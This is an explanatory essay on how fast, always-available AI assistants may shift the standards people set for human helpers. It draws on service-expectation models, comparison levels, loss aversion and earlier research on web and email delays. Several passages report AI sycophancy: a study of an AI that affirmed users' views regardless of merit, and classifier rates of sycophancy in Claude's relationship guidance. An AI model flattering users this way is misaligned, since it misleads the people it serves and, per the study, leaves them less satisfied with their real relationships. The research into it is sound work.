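# How tireless AI helpers may change what people expect from human helpers

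## What would it mean for AI to change what people expect from human helpers?

AI assistants such as ChatGPT answer within seconds, at any hour, for as long as the user keeps asking, which teachers, doctors, friends and shop staff cannot do. Suppose a student has worked through a term's statistics problems with a chatbot, mostly late at night, asking for each explanation again in simpler words until it made sense. One midnight she emails her teacher a question that only the teacher can settle, and the teacher replies shortly after noon the next day. A couple of years earlier, the student would have thought that prompt. Now she is annoyed and thinks the teacher should have replied sooner.

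The worry is that cases like hers may be common, and that using AI makes people less tolerant of slowness, error and absence in human helpers. A human helper here is anyone, paid or unpaid, whom a person turns to for service, teaching, care, advice or support. The teacher did nothing new, so any change was in the student.

Many people could be affected. OpenAI's head of consumer products put ChatGPT's weekly users at 1.2 billion in November 2026, according to *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology news site IT之家. Most of that use has little to do with personal support. In the United States, Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found that 49% of adults use chatbots, with 20% using them for medical advice and 10% for emotional support or advice. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), a separate survey from Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future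 Center, gives a similar figure. It found that 27% of internet-using adults use AI for social or personal purposes, and that 38% of those, or about 10% of all internet-using adults, have asked it for advice on matters such as relationships.

### What a helper will do and what a helper ought to do

A predicted expectation is what a person thinks a helper will do, and a normative expectation is what the person thinks the helper ought to do. The student may know that her teacher sleeps, teaches all morning and opens email at lunch. If so, she correctly predicted a reply at noon, and her complaint is that it ought to have come sooner.

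People's predictions about what human helpers will do can change separately from their norms about what helpers should do. A student who expects a slow reply from a teacher takes the question to a chatbot and thinks no worse of anyone, while a student whose norm has shifted holds the delay against the teacher. Months of using a chatbot give a student no evidence about when teachers answer email, so there is no obvious reason for her prediction to change, and most of the worry is therefore about norms.

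Marketing researchers made a version of this distinction long before chatbots. *The Nature and Determinants of Customer Expectations of Service* (Zeithaml, Berry and Parasuraman, 1993) reports on 16 focus groups, averaging nine people each, with customers of insurers, hotels, repair firms and a truck rental business, and distinguishes three levels of expectation. Desired service is what the customer hopes for, a blend of what can be and what should be. Adequate service is the least the customer will accept. Predicted service is what the customer thinks is likely. The first two are norms, and customers seemed to hold them at once. One participant said, "your expectations don't change but your tolerance changes".

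### The zone of tolerance

The zone of tolerance is the range between the service a person hopes for and the least they will accept. Service can vary a good deal within this range without causing complaint.

Suppose the student hopes for a reply within 1 hour and accepts anything up to 24. A reply after 12 hours is slower than she hoped, but acceptable. If her limit drops to 8 hours, the same reply becomes unacceptable, although the teacher did nothing different. If she instead starts hoping for a reply within a minute but keeps her 24-hour limit, the 12-hour reply falls slightly further short of her hopes but is still acceptable.

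| | Hoped-for reply | Latest acceptable reply | A 12-hour reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1 hour | 24 hours | Acceptable |
| Only the limit moves | 1 hour | 8 hours | A failure |
| Only the hope moves | 1 minute | 24 hours | Acceptable |

Zeithaml and colleagues thought most of the movement would be in the minimum people accept, which rises and falls readily with circumstances, while the level they hope for creeps upwards with experience. Two of the circumstances they list bear directly on AI. People set a higher minimum when they believe they could get better service elsewhere or do the job themselves, and when they predict good service. A chatbot that explains statistics at midnight is plausibly such an alternative to a teacher, even for someone who has never consciously compared the two.

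But the same model can also explain the student's annoyance without AI. Urgency and earlier failures both raise the minimum people will accept. One car repair customer was understanding about a first failure but expected to be less patient with a second. The student might have been just as annoyed in 2019 if she had a deadline the next morning or if the teacher had already failed to answer one email.

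The model also separates satisfaction from judgements of quality. Satisfaction depends on how the service compares with the prediction, while judgements of quality depend on how it compares with the hoped-for and acceptable levels. The student could expect a noon reply and still think it was poor service, which is one reason a survey question about satisfaction may miss a change in standards.

The 1993 paper's propositions about the zone of tolerance came from group discussions, and later tests have moderately supported them. Javalgi, Dion and Dilorenzo-Aiss (1998), in *An Empirical Assessment of the Zeithaml, Berry and Parasuraman Service Expectations Model*, questioned 267 car repair staff about their parts suppliers. The model succeeded only partly, though buyers appeared to tolerate a range of performance. *A longitudinal study of the zone of tolerance* (2013) used 699 observations from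 a training programme in the telecommunications industry and found that the model predicted changes in satisfaction better than a straight line did. Both tests concern business services, so applying the idea to friends, or to a teacher whom the student does not pay directly, is an extrapolation, though a natural one. Research on close relationships and on economic choice uses similar standards, called the comparison level and the reference point respectively.

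### Tolerance for delay, error and absence

Two people may both accept a reply within 24 hours, but one hardly notices the wait while the other grows steadily more irritated. They differ in their tolerance for delay, which is how little a person's satisfaction falls for each extra unit of waiting. If the first person loses 0.1 points an hour on a ten-point scale and the second loses 0.3, then after 12 hours they are down 1.2 and 3.6 points. AI could make people's satisfaction fall faster as they wait, even if the longest wait they accept stays the same.

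Tolerance for error works the same way, except that it is counted in mistakes rather than hours. Tolerance for absence is counted in the occasions when the helper is asleep, on holiday or busy with someone else. The three tolerances can change independently. The customers in the 1993 focus groups seemed least forgiving of broken promises and mistakes, and the researchers suggested that the zone might have no width for some all-or-nothing qualities.

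People who describe a change in their expectations rarely say whether they now hope for more, have a stricter minimum, or tolerate less. A user quoted in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers' overreliance on companion chatbots (chatbots built or used for an ongoing personal relationship), said that the chatbot "has made it harder for real people to meet my expectations". That could mean higher hopes or a stricter minimum. A participant in *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026), a study of young adults with AI partners, spoke of standards becoming "slightly higher", which is just as ambiguous. *The AI Amplifier Effect* (2026), another study of AI romance, claims that the disagreements and compromises of real relationships become "harder to endure", which is more clearly about tolerance. All three are good evidence that some users notice a change,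 but they cannot show how common it is or whether the same people would have grown choosier anyway.

### Four changes that look similar

When people turn to human helpers less often, it is easy to mistake this for a change in their standards. Someone may ask a chatbot about a rash because it is free, even if they are satisfied with doctors. Using AI also doesn't always mean using people less. PBS reported on a poll by KFF, a health policy organisation, in which about 8 in 10 US adults had sought health information from a professional in the past year and about 3 in 10 from AI tools, so many people must have done both.

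In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had people discuss personal problems with an AI over three weeks. Some used a sycophantic AI, which affirmed their views and reasoning whether or not this was warranted. Others used a neutral one that laid out several perspectives. Those who used the sycophantic AI ended up less satisfied with their real-world social interactions, but the researchers found no drop in the time they spent with other people.

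A person may depend on AI without expecting more from other people. In the Elon survey, 24% of those who use AI for social or personal purposes said they would miss it "a lot" if they could no longer talk to it about personal matters. The figure doesn't show how many of them, if any, are harder on their friends as a result.

How people treat helpers can change separately from what they expect of them. The student may be privately annoyed and still send a warm thank-you. Someone else might get used to giving a chatbot curt orders and then be rude to a waiter whose service they think is good. Ibrahim and colleagues tested something close to this in an additional experiment with 1,099 people. A single conversation with sycophantic AI about a conflict did not make participants blame the other person more or make them less willing to see that person's side.

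Loneliness is distress at a lack of company or closeness. Doctors have raised it as a separate concern, for example in a feature on chatbots by Susan Shelmerdine and Matthew Nour that BMJ Group publicised in December 2025. It need not come with higher expectations of other people, since a lonely person may be delighted with any reply, however late, and a person with plenty of friends may find them all slow to respond.

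One of these changes may well cause another. A stricter standard could lead someone to withdraw from friends, which could make them lonely. That is a reason to measure each change separately, since otherwise nobody could tell which came first.

### Which traits of AI helpers matter

People often say they like AI helpers for being always available, fast, never tired and uncritical. Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) surveyed and interviewed heavy users of ChatGPT and of Replika, a companion chatbot, for *She's Like a Person but Better*. One man said that no human could put up with a very curious person asking "But why?" for "twelve hours a day", but that ChatGPT does.

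A helper can have some of these four qualities without the others. A helpline that is always open may still keep callers in a queue, and a good tutor can be patient for hours while correcting every mistake. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) found that 28% of US adults use chatbots to get health information quickly and 18% to get information they are uncomfortable talking about. A faster doctor would not necessarily win back the second group, because speed does not reduce embarrassment.

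Experimenters can vary the traits one at a time. In the three-week study above, both AIs were equally available and tireless, so the difference in satisfaction reflects affirmation. The study doesn't show what effect speed or constant availability might have. *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) asked participants about delays in a chatbot's answers. Of the written responses, 45% described little or no effect, 31% attributed the delay to the AI thinking, and only 7% mentioned impatience, frustration or similar feelings. A pause in a chat window is much shorter than half a day's wait for an email, but the result suggests that not everyone who uses fast machines is inclined to resent a slow one.

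"Uncritical" is the least consistent of the four. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) drew on a million conversations with its assistant, Claude, of which roughly 6% sought personal guidance. An automatic classifier found sycophancy in 9% of the guidance conversations, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality, according to the passage Willison (2026) quoted on his blog. Claude was therefore unusually agreeable about relationships, the topic on which a friend is most likely to offer an unwelcome opinion.

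In other ways, AI compares poorly with human helpers. Healthcare Dive reported on a Pew survey in which nearly half of those who used chatbots for health information found them very convenient, but only 18% rated them extremely or very accurate. Chatbots also lack a body. A Replika user who took his companion to the park on his phone told Manoli and colleagues that it was not the same as holding hands with a human being. In the Elon survey, 59% of people who use AI for personal purposes would rather talk with friends and family, while 11% would rather talk with AI.

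AI helpers are very prompt and available, but their accuracy is much less impressive. If people's standards follow their experience, they should lose patience with a human helper's delays sooner than with a human helper's mistakes. This is a guess based only on these traits, but an experiment could prove it wrong.

### How to read the statistics

Much of the evidence comes as effect sizes from preregistered studies, some with a mediation analysis, and the three-week study has all of these. An effect size, d, is the difference between two groups' averages in units of standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread; about 0.2 is conventionally small. Satisfaction with social interactions averaged 5.51 out of 7 in the sycophantic group and 5.70 in the neutral group, a d of 0.20. If scores follow a bell curve, a random member of the neutral group would be more satisfied than a random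 member of the sycophantic group about 56 times in 100, where 50 would mean no difference. In a preregistered study, researchers publish their plan before they see the data, which makes it harder to hunt for a pleasing result afterwards. However, Ibrahim and colleagues listed social satisfaction in their plan as an exploratory measure, outside their four primary outcomes, and they disclosed several departures from the plan. A mediation analysis estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step, in this case the gap between how well participants felt other people understood them and how well they felt the AI did. Sycophantic AI narrowed that gap from 0.56 points to 0.13, and the narrowing statistically accounted for 41% of the fall in satisfaction. The researchers assigned the AIs at random but could not do the same with the gap, so something else may have shifted both the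 gap and the satisfaction.

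## How could experience with a machine change the standard set for a person?

People in Ibrahim and colleagues' study felt almost as well understood by an AI as by other people, and that feeling could affect how someone judges a friend or a teacher. Psychologists, economists and philosophers have described several other ways that experience with a machine could affect such judgements, most of them before chatbots existed. Some would make people judge human helpers more harshly, while others would leave their judgement alone or make them more patient.

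### The comparison level

The American psychologists John Thibaut and Harold Kelley argued in *The Social Psychology of Groups* (1959) that people judge a relationship against a comparison level, a standard they build from their own past relationships and from watching other people's. Rusbult (1980), in *Commitment and Satisfaction in Romantic Associations*, wrote this as a subtraction:

satisfaction = value of the relationship − comparison level

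The value of the relationship is the sum of everything good and bad about it, weighted by how much the person cares about each item. The comparison level is the average value the person has come to expect.

Suppose the help a woman has had from people averages 5 out of 10, so her comparison level is 5. If a friend gives her help worth 5.5, she is satisfied, because it exceeds that level by half a point. She then starts using an AI whose help is worth 8. If the AI counts for a fifth of her comparison level and people for the rest, the level rises to 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 8 = 5.6. The friend's help, still worth 5.5, is now 0.1 below it.

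If the AI has a weight of w, her standard is 5 + 3w, so the friend starts to disappoint her once w passes one sixth. If w is 0, her standard stays the same, however good the AI is. Whether her standard changes therefore depends on whether she counts help from an AI as the same kind of thing as help from people. Thibaut and Kelley were writing about people, and their theory doesn't settle the question. Harry Helson's related adaptation-level theory is broader. As *Contextual effects in salary satisfaction* describes it, people judge new stimuli against a weighted average of all stimuli, "past and present, real or imagined". On that view, a weight of exactly 0 would be surprising in someone who uses a chatbot every day, though the weight could be tiny.

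Averaging can also lower a standard. If the AI's accuracy is worth only 4, the woman's standard for accuracy falls to 4.8, and she becomes slightly easier to please. Someone who has spent months correcting a chatbot's mistakes might become more forgiving of a friend's mistakes but less patient with the friend's slowness. If AI users became stricter about everything, including what AI does badly, the comparison level would be a poor explanation for the change.

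### Somewhere else to go

Thibaut and Kelley also described a comparison level for alternatives, which is the quality of a person's best other option. It affects whether people stay in a relationship, whereas the ordinary comparison level affects how satisfied they are with it.

Rusbult tested whether satisfaction and commitment differ in this way. She asked 171 students to imagine that their partner had moved away and that they had since met another possible partner. When the newcomer was more attractive, the students felt less committed to the existing partner, but their satisfaction with the relationship did not change significantly. Distance did reduce satisfaction, which averaged 4.44 on a nine-point scale when the partner had moved 60 miles away and 3.99 when the partner had moved 1,000. Rusbult also surveyed 111 students about their own relationships. Knowing the quality of their alternatives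 improved her predictions of commitment but not of satisfaction.

A student who sees a chatbot purely as an alternative will email her teacher less often and be just as pleased with the replies. From the outside, she looks like someone whose standards have risen. Researchers could distinguish the two cases by studying people who lose access to the chatbot, for instance when their subscriptions lapse. If the chatbot was only an alternative, the student will be as content with her teacher's help as before, but if it raised her comparison level, she will be disappointed, at least until enough ordinary human help has brought her average down again.

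Rusbult found that people were more committed to relationships in which they had invested more time. A good chatbot should therefore draw people away from an old friend less easily than from a company's helpline.

These results seem to conflict with the claim by Zeithaml and colleagues that better alternatives raise the minimum service people will accept. This may be partly because "the minimum people will accept" can mean the least they will accept before going elsewhere or without feeling let down. Alternatives clearly affect when people go elsewhere, but Rusbult's studies suggest that they do little to make people feel let down, at least by romantic partners. Rusbult, Martz and Agnew later developed a questionnaire that measures satisfaction and the quality of alternatives separately (*The Investment Model Scale*, 1998), and researchers could adapt it for chatbot users.

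There is less evidence for the comparison level itself. Rusbult didn't try to measure it, because she thought most people cannot separate what a relationship gives them from what they expect in general. Schaefer and Kornienko, in *Comparison processes in social exchange networks*, note that researchers studying social exchange have looked almost exclusively at alternatives.

### Reference points

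Economists have a similar idea, with an important twist. Tversky and Kahneman (1991), in *Loss Aversion in Riskless Choice*, proposed that people see outcomes as gains or losses from a reference level, and that losses have more impact than gains. A simple value function for this is

v(x) = x for a gain, and v(x) = 2x for a loss,

where x is the distance from the reference point. The 2 is a round number. In experiments with gambles that they published in 1992, Tversky and Kahneman estimated it at about 2.25.

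Suppose the student's reference point for a teacher's reply is 24 hours, and a loss feels twice as large to her as an equal gain. A reply after 12 hours is a gain of 12, and each further hour of waiting reduces that gain by 1. If using a chatbot moves her reference point to 8 hours, the same reply is a loss of 4, which feels like 8, and each further hour of waiting feels twice as bad as it did before.

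Subtracting a comparison level would lower a person's satisfaction by the same amount however long the wait. Under loss aversion, satisfaction would fall faster once the wait passes the reference point. If AI moves that point, the faster fall should begin after a shorter wait for heavy users than for other people.

In the fuller version of the theory, however, each extra unit of loss hurts less than the one before. If a chatbot moved the student's reference point all the way to a few seconds, every human reply would be a large loss. She would be annoyed with everyone, but she might hardly care whether a reply took 12 hours or 13.

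Loss aversion shows up outside the laboratory. *Reference dependence loss aversion and brand choice* fitted a model that includes it to supermarket scanner data, and the model predicted shoppers' choices better than a standard one. Zhang and Narayandas (2025), in *Impact of AI Adoption on the Sentiment of Customer Service Agents*, suggest that a shifted reference point explains why agents who had AI support in one channel felt worse when they worked in channels without it.

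The theory's weakness is that it doesn't specify the reference point. For the student, it could be the chatbot's last answer, the teacher's last answer, or the reply time the teacher promised in September. A researcher who picks the reference point after seeing the results can use the theory to explain almost any outcome.

### Wrong predictions

Marketing researchers often explain satisfaction by how much better or worse an outcome was than people expected. Richard Oliver's *A Cognitive Model of the Antecedents and Consequences of Satisfaction Decisions* (1980) models satisfaction as depending on both the expectation and this difference, which Oliver called disconfirmation. A two-stage field study of people who did and did not get a flu shot supported the model.

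If "expected" here means "predicted", AI can cause disappointment only by changing people's predictions. The student knows that her teacher sleeps, so she has no obvious reason to change hers. But a customer typing into a shop's chat window may not know whether software or a member of staff is answering. After a month of instant replies, she predicts another one and is unpleasantly surprised by a four-minute wait for a person.

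Disappointment caused by a wrong prediction should fade with experience. After a few four-minute waits, the customer predicts four minutes and is no longer let down. A change in what she thinks staff ought to do would not fade in the same way. Asking people for their predictions and then following the same people for several weeks could help researchers tell the two apart.

A single formula probably oversimplifies how expectations relate to satisfaction. *An Extended Perspective on the Antecedents of Satisfaction* drew on a large field study and found that expectations, disconfirmation and satisfaction are related differently in satisfied and dissatisfied customers, so a model that fits one group may not fit the other.

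### Contrast and assimilation

Bless and Schwarz (2010) set out the inclusion/exclusion model in *Mental Construal and the Emergence of Assimilation and Contrast Effects*. To evaluate something, people form two mental pictures on the spot, one of the thing itself and one of a standard to compare it with. Both draw on whatever comes to mind most easily. The judgement shifts towards information included in the picture of the thing (assimilation) and away from information included in the standard (contrast).

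The same example can move a judgment toward itself or away from itself, depending on what is being judged. In one of Bless and Schwarz's experiments, thinking about a scandal-ridden politician led people to rate politicians in general as less trustworthy but other individual politicians as more trustworthy. They explain the pattern with Richard Nixon and Newt Gingrich as imagined examples. Nixon belongs in people's picture of politicians because he is one, but he is a different person from Gingrich, so he can only serve as a comparison when they judge Gingrich.

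A patient chatbot could have the opposite effect to the one that thinking about Nixon has on ratings of politicians. A student who has just had a good answer from the chatbot might rate the help she gets in general more highly, since the chatbot is part of that help, but rate her teacher's help lower. If so, survey ratings of help in general could rise while ratings of every individual human helper fell.

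Assimilation would make people seem more like AI, for better or worse depending on the quality being compared. Chatbots seem more patient than most people, so assimilation would make a teacher seem more patient too. But chatbots also seem to have less of a mind than people do, and Kim and McGill (2024), in *AI-induced dehumanization*, found that when an AI seemed emotionally capable, people saw other human beings as less human. A diner who sees a waiter that way may care less that the waiter is at the end of a ten-hour shift. Assimilation could therefore make people less tolerant of human helpers without raising any standard, because ordinary human excuses would count for less.

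Putting AI in a separate category from people may therefore not stop it from changing the standard they set for a person. In the comparison-level example, the AI had no effect if the woman gave it no weight. But in the inclusion/exclusion model, people often use what they exclude from a category as a standard for judging its members. The AI has no effect only if they treat it as irrelevant to the judgment.

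How much one example changes a standard also depends on how many other examples the standard includes. Bless and Schwarz report that adding one disgraced politician to a comparison group changed judgements more when the group was small. The weight of 0.2 in the earlier example can likewise be read as one AI among five equally weighted helpers. If the AI's help is worth 8 and each of the four people's help is worth 5, the average is 5.6. With 19 people, the average is 5.15, and the friend whose help is worth 5.5 still meets the standard. With only one person, the average is 6.5, and the friend falls a point short. If people weigh their helpers equally, AI should raise standards most among those who have few people to turn to.

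Graeber and Enke (2026), in *Comparisons*, offer another way to predict the direction. They argue that people who are unsure how to turn the facts into a decision use comparison points as information. Comparison points tied to the facts, such as a typical hourly wage, produce contrast, while those tied to the decision or its outcome, such as typical daily earnings, produce assimilation. For help, this implies that someone unsure how to rate a two-hour reply will be harsher after learning that helpers usually answer in seconds, and kinder after learning that most people give five stars.

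A good test would keep the AI the same and change only how people categorise it. Wänke, Bless and Schwarz did this with a bottle of wine, which they showed alongside lobster, cigarettes and a TV guide. People who had first sorted the wine with the lobster, as food, liked it more than people who had sorted it with the cigarettes, as something that doesn't spoil. An experimenter could likewise ask some chatbot users which of their helpers give advice, grouping the chatbot with their friends, and ask others which of their helpers need sleep, separating it from them. If the choice of question changes how users rate a friend, categorisation is the cause. It would also help to vary when users give the rating. Because people form these mental pictures on the spot, contrast should be strongest just after a chat, whereas a comparison level built over years should still affect ratings a week later.

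Such effects may be small. Bless and Schwarz cite a 1980 study by Kenrick and Gutierres in which watching a TV show with very attractive actors made people rate their own partners as less attractive. But Balzarini and colleagues (2017) ran three preregistered replications of a later study from the same line of research, in which men had seen erotic images, and found no effect on how the men rated their partners. Brief exposure to something better may do little to change how people see someone they know well.

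### Losing practice

People's standards may also stay the same while people become less tolerant of anyone who falls short. Sherry Turkle, a sociologist at MIT, argued in *Alone Together* (2011) that sociable machines offer companionship without the demands of friendship, and that people may come to prefer this. The philosopher Shannon Vallor, in *Social Networking Technology and the Virtues* (2010), counted patience among the virtues that people develop through conversation. It is awkward to walk out on someone who is boring you, so you learn to stay. In *Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age* (2015), she compared moral skills to craft skills, which workers lost when machines took over the tasks that had kept them in practice.

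One argument is that patience with other people is partly a skill, which people develop in situations they can't easily leave and lose without practice. A chatbot requires no patience, since the user can interrupt it, change the subject or close the window without offending anyone. If chatbots replaced enough human contact, people would find it harder to sit through a friend's long story, even if the friend told it as well as before.

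Two of these steps are doubtful. Patience may not be a single skill, since many people are patient with small children but impatient with shop assistants. And a chatbot may mostly replace web searches, which didn't teach people patience.

If the argument is right, the damage should depend on how much human contact people give up, and hardly at all on the quality of the AI. A dull, slow chatbot would do as much harm as a brilliant one if it took the same amount of time away from other people. The effect should take months to appear. It should also appear in situations where AI can't take the person's place, such as when a parent waits for a toddler to put on a shoe. The student would still think a day is a reasonable time for a teacher to answer an email, but would find the wait harder to bear.

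Loss of practice probably doesn't explain what Ibrahim and colleagues found, since their participants spent no less time with other people. It could still be the explanation if participants kept having the easy conversations with people but took the difficult ones to the AI.

Turkle's book is subtitled *Why We Expect More from Technology and Less from Each Other*. If that means people predict less kindness from each other, then by Oliver's reasoning an ordinary kindness should come as a pleasant surprise, which could offset some of the lost patience.

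### Reasons to expect no change, or more patience

People often hold different kinds of helper to different standards. They don't think less of a friend for doing long division more slowly than a calculator. But keeping a separate standard for a chatbot is harder, because a chatbot gives advice and comfort, as friends do.

People may also find it easier to keep separate standards for humans and AI on some traits than on others. They know that a teacher has to sleep, which gives them a good reason to ignore the chatbot's speed when they judge the teacher. They have less reason to ignore its patience, since most teachers could be more patient if they tried. So people's standards may not rise most for speed, even though that is where AI's advantage is largest.

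Reminding people that an AI is only a machine might not stop them from judging human helpers against it. Schwarz and Strack asked first-year university students to recall a good or bad event from the last two years. Good memories made the students more satisfied with their present lives, and bad ones less. When the researchers added the words "that is, before you came to the university", the effect reversed. Marking the events as part of an earlier period made them a standard of comparison, though one might have expected it to make them irrelevant.

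Imitation could make people more patient. Albert Bandura's experiments in the 1960s showed that children copy adults they watch, and people may copy a chatbot that calmly explains the same thing five times. A student who has had this kind of help might explain things more calmly to a classmate. It is less clear that she would wait more calmly for her teacher, since the chatbot has only shown her how to give help. She may also learn little from it about self-control, because it never visibly struggles to keep its temper.

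An experimenter could test whether imitation or contrast has the stronger effect by giving some people a patient chatbot and others a curt one that is equally fast. The patient chatbot's users will judge people more harshly if contrast is stronger and be gentler with them if imitation is.

AI could also improve the help that people give. If students take their routine questions to a chatbot, the teacher gets fewer emails and may answer the rest sooner. A friend who hears about the same bad boss once a week instead of every evening may listen better. In the earlier example, if the friend's help improves from 5.5 to 6, it exceeds even the raised standard of 5.6. Zhang and Narayandas found that AI support improved the mood of agents who worked only in the chat channel, which is at least consistent with the idea that AI can make helping less draining. AI may also make people less demanding. According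 to Zeithaml and colleagues, urgency raises the minimum people will accept, and a chatbot can meet some of the urgent need at midnight.

However, employers may respond to a lighter load by cutting staff. And if AI takes the easy questions, the ones that reach a person will be harder and take longer, so human helpers could look slower even if they work just as fast as before. To detect relief, researchers would have to record what the helpers did. In an experiment where every participant gets the same scripted reply from a person, relief can't affect the results, so any change must come from the participant.

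### Mechanisms and predictions

| Mechanism | Effect on how people judge a human helper | Observation that would set it apart |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison level | Less satisfied where AI is better, more satisfied where it is worse | Lasts for a time after people stop using AI |
| Comparison level for alternatives | Turn to the helper less, but are equally satisfied | People return contented when they lose access to AI |
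| Reference point | Less satisfied, and more sensitive to delay | Satisfaction starts to fall steeply at a shorter wait |
| Disconfirmation | Disappointed when the helper is worse than predicted | Fades as predictions correct themselves |
| Contrast | Individual helpers seem worse | Strongest just after using AI |
| Assimilation | Helpers seem more like AI: more patient, or less human | Appears when people group AI with human helpers |
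| Loss of practice | More irritated, with the same standards | Depends on human contact lost, whatever the AI's quality |
| Separate standards | No change | Holds even among heavy users of very good AI |
| Imitation | More patient | Appears with a patient AI but not a curt one |
| Relief of helpers | More satisfied | Disappears when the helper's behaviour is held constant |

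## Did earlier fast technologies make people less patient with one another?

If using a fast service makes people less patient, the effect should have appeared before chatbots, because broadband, search engines, email and voice assistants all got people used to shorter waits. But most of the research is about patience with technology, and people can become less patient with machines without becoming less patient with one another.

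### Waiting for a video to start

In *Video Stream Quality Impacts Viewer Behavior*, Krishnan and Sitaraman (2013) analysed 23 million attempts by 6.7 million viewers to watch online videos. The video players recorded how long each video took to start and whether the viewer left before it did. Hardly anyone left in the first two seconds. After that, each extra second of waiting drove away roughly another 5.8% of viewers.

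Viewers waited longer for long videos than for short ones. The researchers paired people who had given up on a short video with people who had given up on a long one, in the same country, on the same site and with the same type of connection. The short-video viewer left sooner in more of the pairs, by a margin of 11.5 percentage points. They compare this to travellers who accept a 30-minute check-in for a four-hour flight but not for a ten-minute bus ride. By the same logic, people might wait longer for a teacher than for a chatbot if they think the teacher's answer is worth more.

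Krishnan and Sitaraman tested whether people with faster connections were less patient by pairing viewers who had given up on the same video in the same country. The share of pairs in which the viewer on fibre broadband left sooner was 38 percentage points higher than the share in which the viewer on a mobile connection did. If there were no ties, the fibre viewer left sooner in about 69 of every 100 pairs. One would expect this if fast connections move people's reference points.

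That explanation is open to doubt, though. The differences between types of wired connection were much smaller, and the comparison of cable with DSL, which the researchers rank as slower, was inconclusive. Most of the gap was therefore between mobile connections and all the others, and people watching on a phone may differ in other ways, such as being on a train with little else to do.

The comparison also includes only people who gave up, which could create a gap by itself. Suppose that on every connection, half the viewers will wait 3 seconds and half will wait 10. If videos take 15 seconds to start on a slow connection, everyone gives up, after 6.5 seconds on average. If they take 5 seconds on a fast connection, only the 3-second viewers give up. Viewers on the fast connection then look less patient, although both groups are equally patient.

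Even a sound comparison of this kind would be less convincing than following the same people before and after they got fibre, because it would compare different people at one time. Krishnan and Sitaraman mention two findings as signs that web users have become less patient over the years, but these don't show a trend, because abandoning a website is a much stronger reaction than searching slightly less. A 2006 survey of 1,058 online shoppers led to a "4-second rule" for when people abandon a slow website, while later research found that a delay of 0.4 seconds made people search less.

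The study also has some evidence on tolerance for error. Most viewers who would otherwise have come back still did so after a video failed to play. Of viewers whose visit ended with such a failure, 25% came back within a week, compared with 27% after a normal visit. The gap was still about two points when the researchers matched viewers on how much they had watched before and other factors.

### Slowing down Google

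*Speed Matters for Google Web Search* (Brutlag, 2009) describes experiments in which Google delayed search results by 50 to 400 milliseconds for some users and compared them with a control group. A 50-millisecond delay had no measurable effect. With a 400-millisecond delay, users made 0.59% fewer searches a day over six weeks.

Users given the slower service made 0.44% fewer searches than the control group in the first three weeks and 0.74% fewer in the last three, which suggests that they were not getting used to the delay. In the five weeks after Google removed it, they still made 0.21% fewer searches than the control group.

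People may have kept their old standard and become increasingly annoyed. Or they may have been slow to notice the delay, or have gradually found other ways to look things up. Someone who had moved to another search engine might not discover that Google was fast again, which would explain why the effect outlasted the delay. Google counted only searches, and as with Rusbult's students, how often people turn to something can change separately from how satisfied they are with it.

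Google's experiment also made a fast service slower, whereas the worry about AI is that a fast new service will make people less patient with human helpers, who are as slow as before. A closer test would be to speed up a service for some people, return it to its normal speed, and check whether they then like it less than people who never had the faster version.

### Waiting for a reply

Research on email and messaging is closer to the question, because it is about people waiting for people. At some point before 2018, almost 25% of respondents expected co-workers to answer an email within an hour, according to Toister Performance Solutions' *Co-workers have high expectations for email response times*, a customer service consultant's poll. By 2020 the figure was 41.3%, in a group of 275 people whom the same consultant describes in Toister Performance Solutions' *How quickly should you respond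 to email?*

That looks like a tightening norm, but the samples are not strictly comparable, and "expect" could mean either predict or demand. Another measure hardly changed. Toister Performance Solutions' *Customers and Co-workers Expect Faster Email Responses* reports that 74% expected a co-worker's reply within four hours in 2013 and 78% in 2014.

Customers' expectations of businesses even loosened in one respect. The share of US customers who expected a reply within 15 minutes fell from 14.9% in 2015 to 13.6% in 2018 and 11.3% in 2020. In the 2020 survey, 36.3% of people aged 55 to 64 wanted a business to reply within an hour, compared with 28.7% of those aged 25 to 34, which is the opposite of what one would expect if growing up with fast technology made people impatient.

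People often answer email within an hour. *Evolution of Conversations in the Age of Email Overload* (2015) measured reply times between pairs of email users. Half of the replies came within 47 minutes and more than 90% within a day, and the most common reply time was two minutes. These figures leave out emails that nobody answered. Still, someone who expects a reply within an hour could have learned that expectation from other people's replies rather than from machines.

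People also have different expectations of the same friend on different apps. In *What's up with WhatsApp?*, Church and de Oliveira (2013) interviewed nine WhatsApp users in Spain, who generally found it more immediate than ordinary texting. One said he didn't need an answer straight away but knew the other person would read the message. WhatsApp showed when someone had last been online, and another interviewee found it annoying that people used this to guess why he hadn't replied.

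People's reactions to a delay can depend as much on why they think it happened as on how long it lasts. *Reply Speed as Nonverbal Cue in Text Messaging*, which surveyed 213 female college students in Japan, found that feelings such as sadness and anger set in sooner when the students knew that the other person had read their message. They could then no longer explain the delay by assuming that their friend hadn't seen it. A chatbot's speed, unlike a read receipt, doesn't rule out that explanation for a human helper's delay.

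People who receive messages also feel pressure to reply. In Google research reported by Fortune (2018), people felt they should answer a message within anywhere from 20 minutes to the end of the day. Senders grew anxious as they waited, and a late reply could feel like a snub.

But people may think others are less patient than they are. Giurge and Bohns (2021), in *You Don't Need to Answer Right Away!*, ran eight preregistered experiments with 4,004 people. In one, they asked public employees in Spain to recall non-urgent emails from evenings or weekends. Those who recalled receiving such emails rated the sender's expectation of an immediate reply at 3.64 out of 7, while those who recalled sending them rated their own expectation at 2.63. Across the experiments, the gap between receivers and senders was d = 0.54. Receivers' estimates fell when the sender included a short note saying the email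 wasn't urgent.

The same bias could affect evidence about AI. Teachers who say that students now want instant answers may be right, or they may be overestimating how much students want them. Researchers need to ask the students as well.

### Children and voice assistants

When voice assistants such as Siri and Alexa became common, parents worried that children who gave them orders would start ordering people about. In *Can Conversational Agents Change the Way Children Talk to People?*, Hiniker, Wang and colleagues (2021) tested whether a habit learned with a machine would carry over to people. The habit was a way of ending a delay, so the study is partly about patience.

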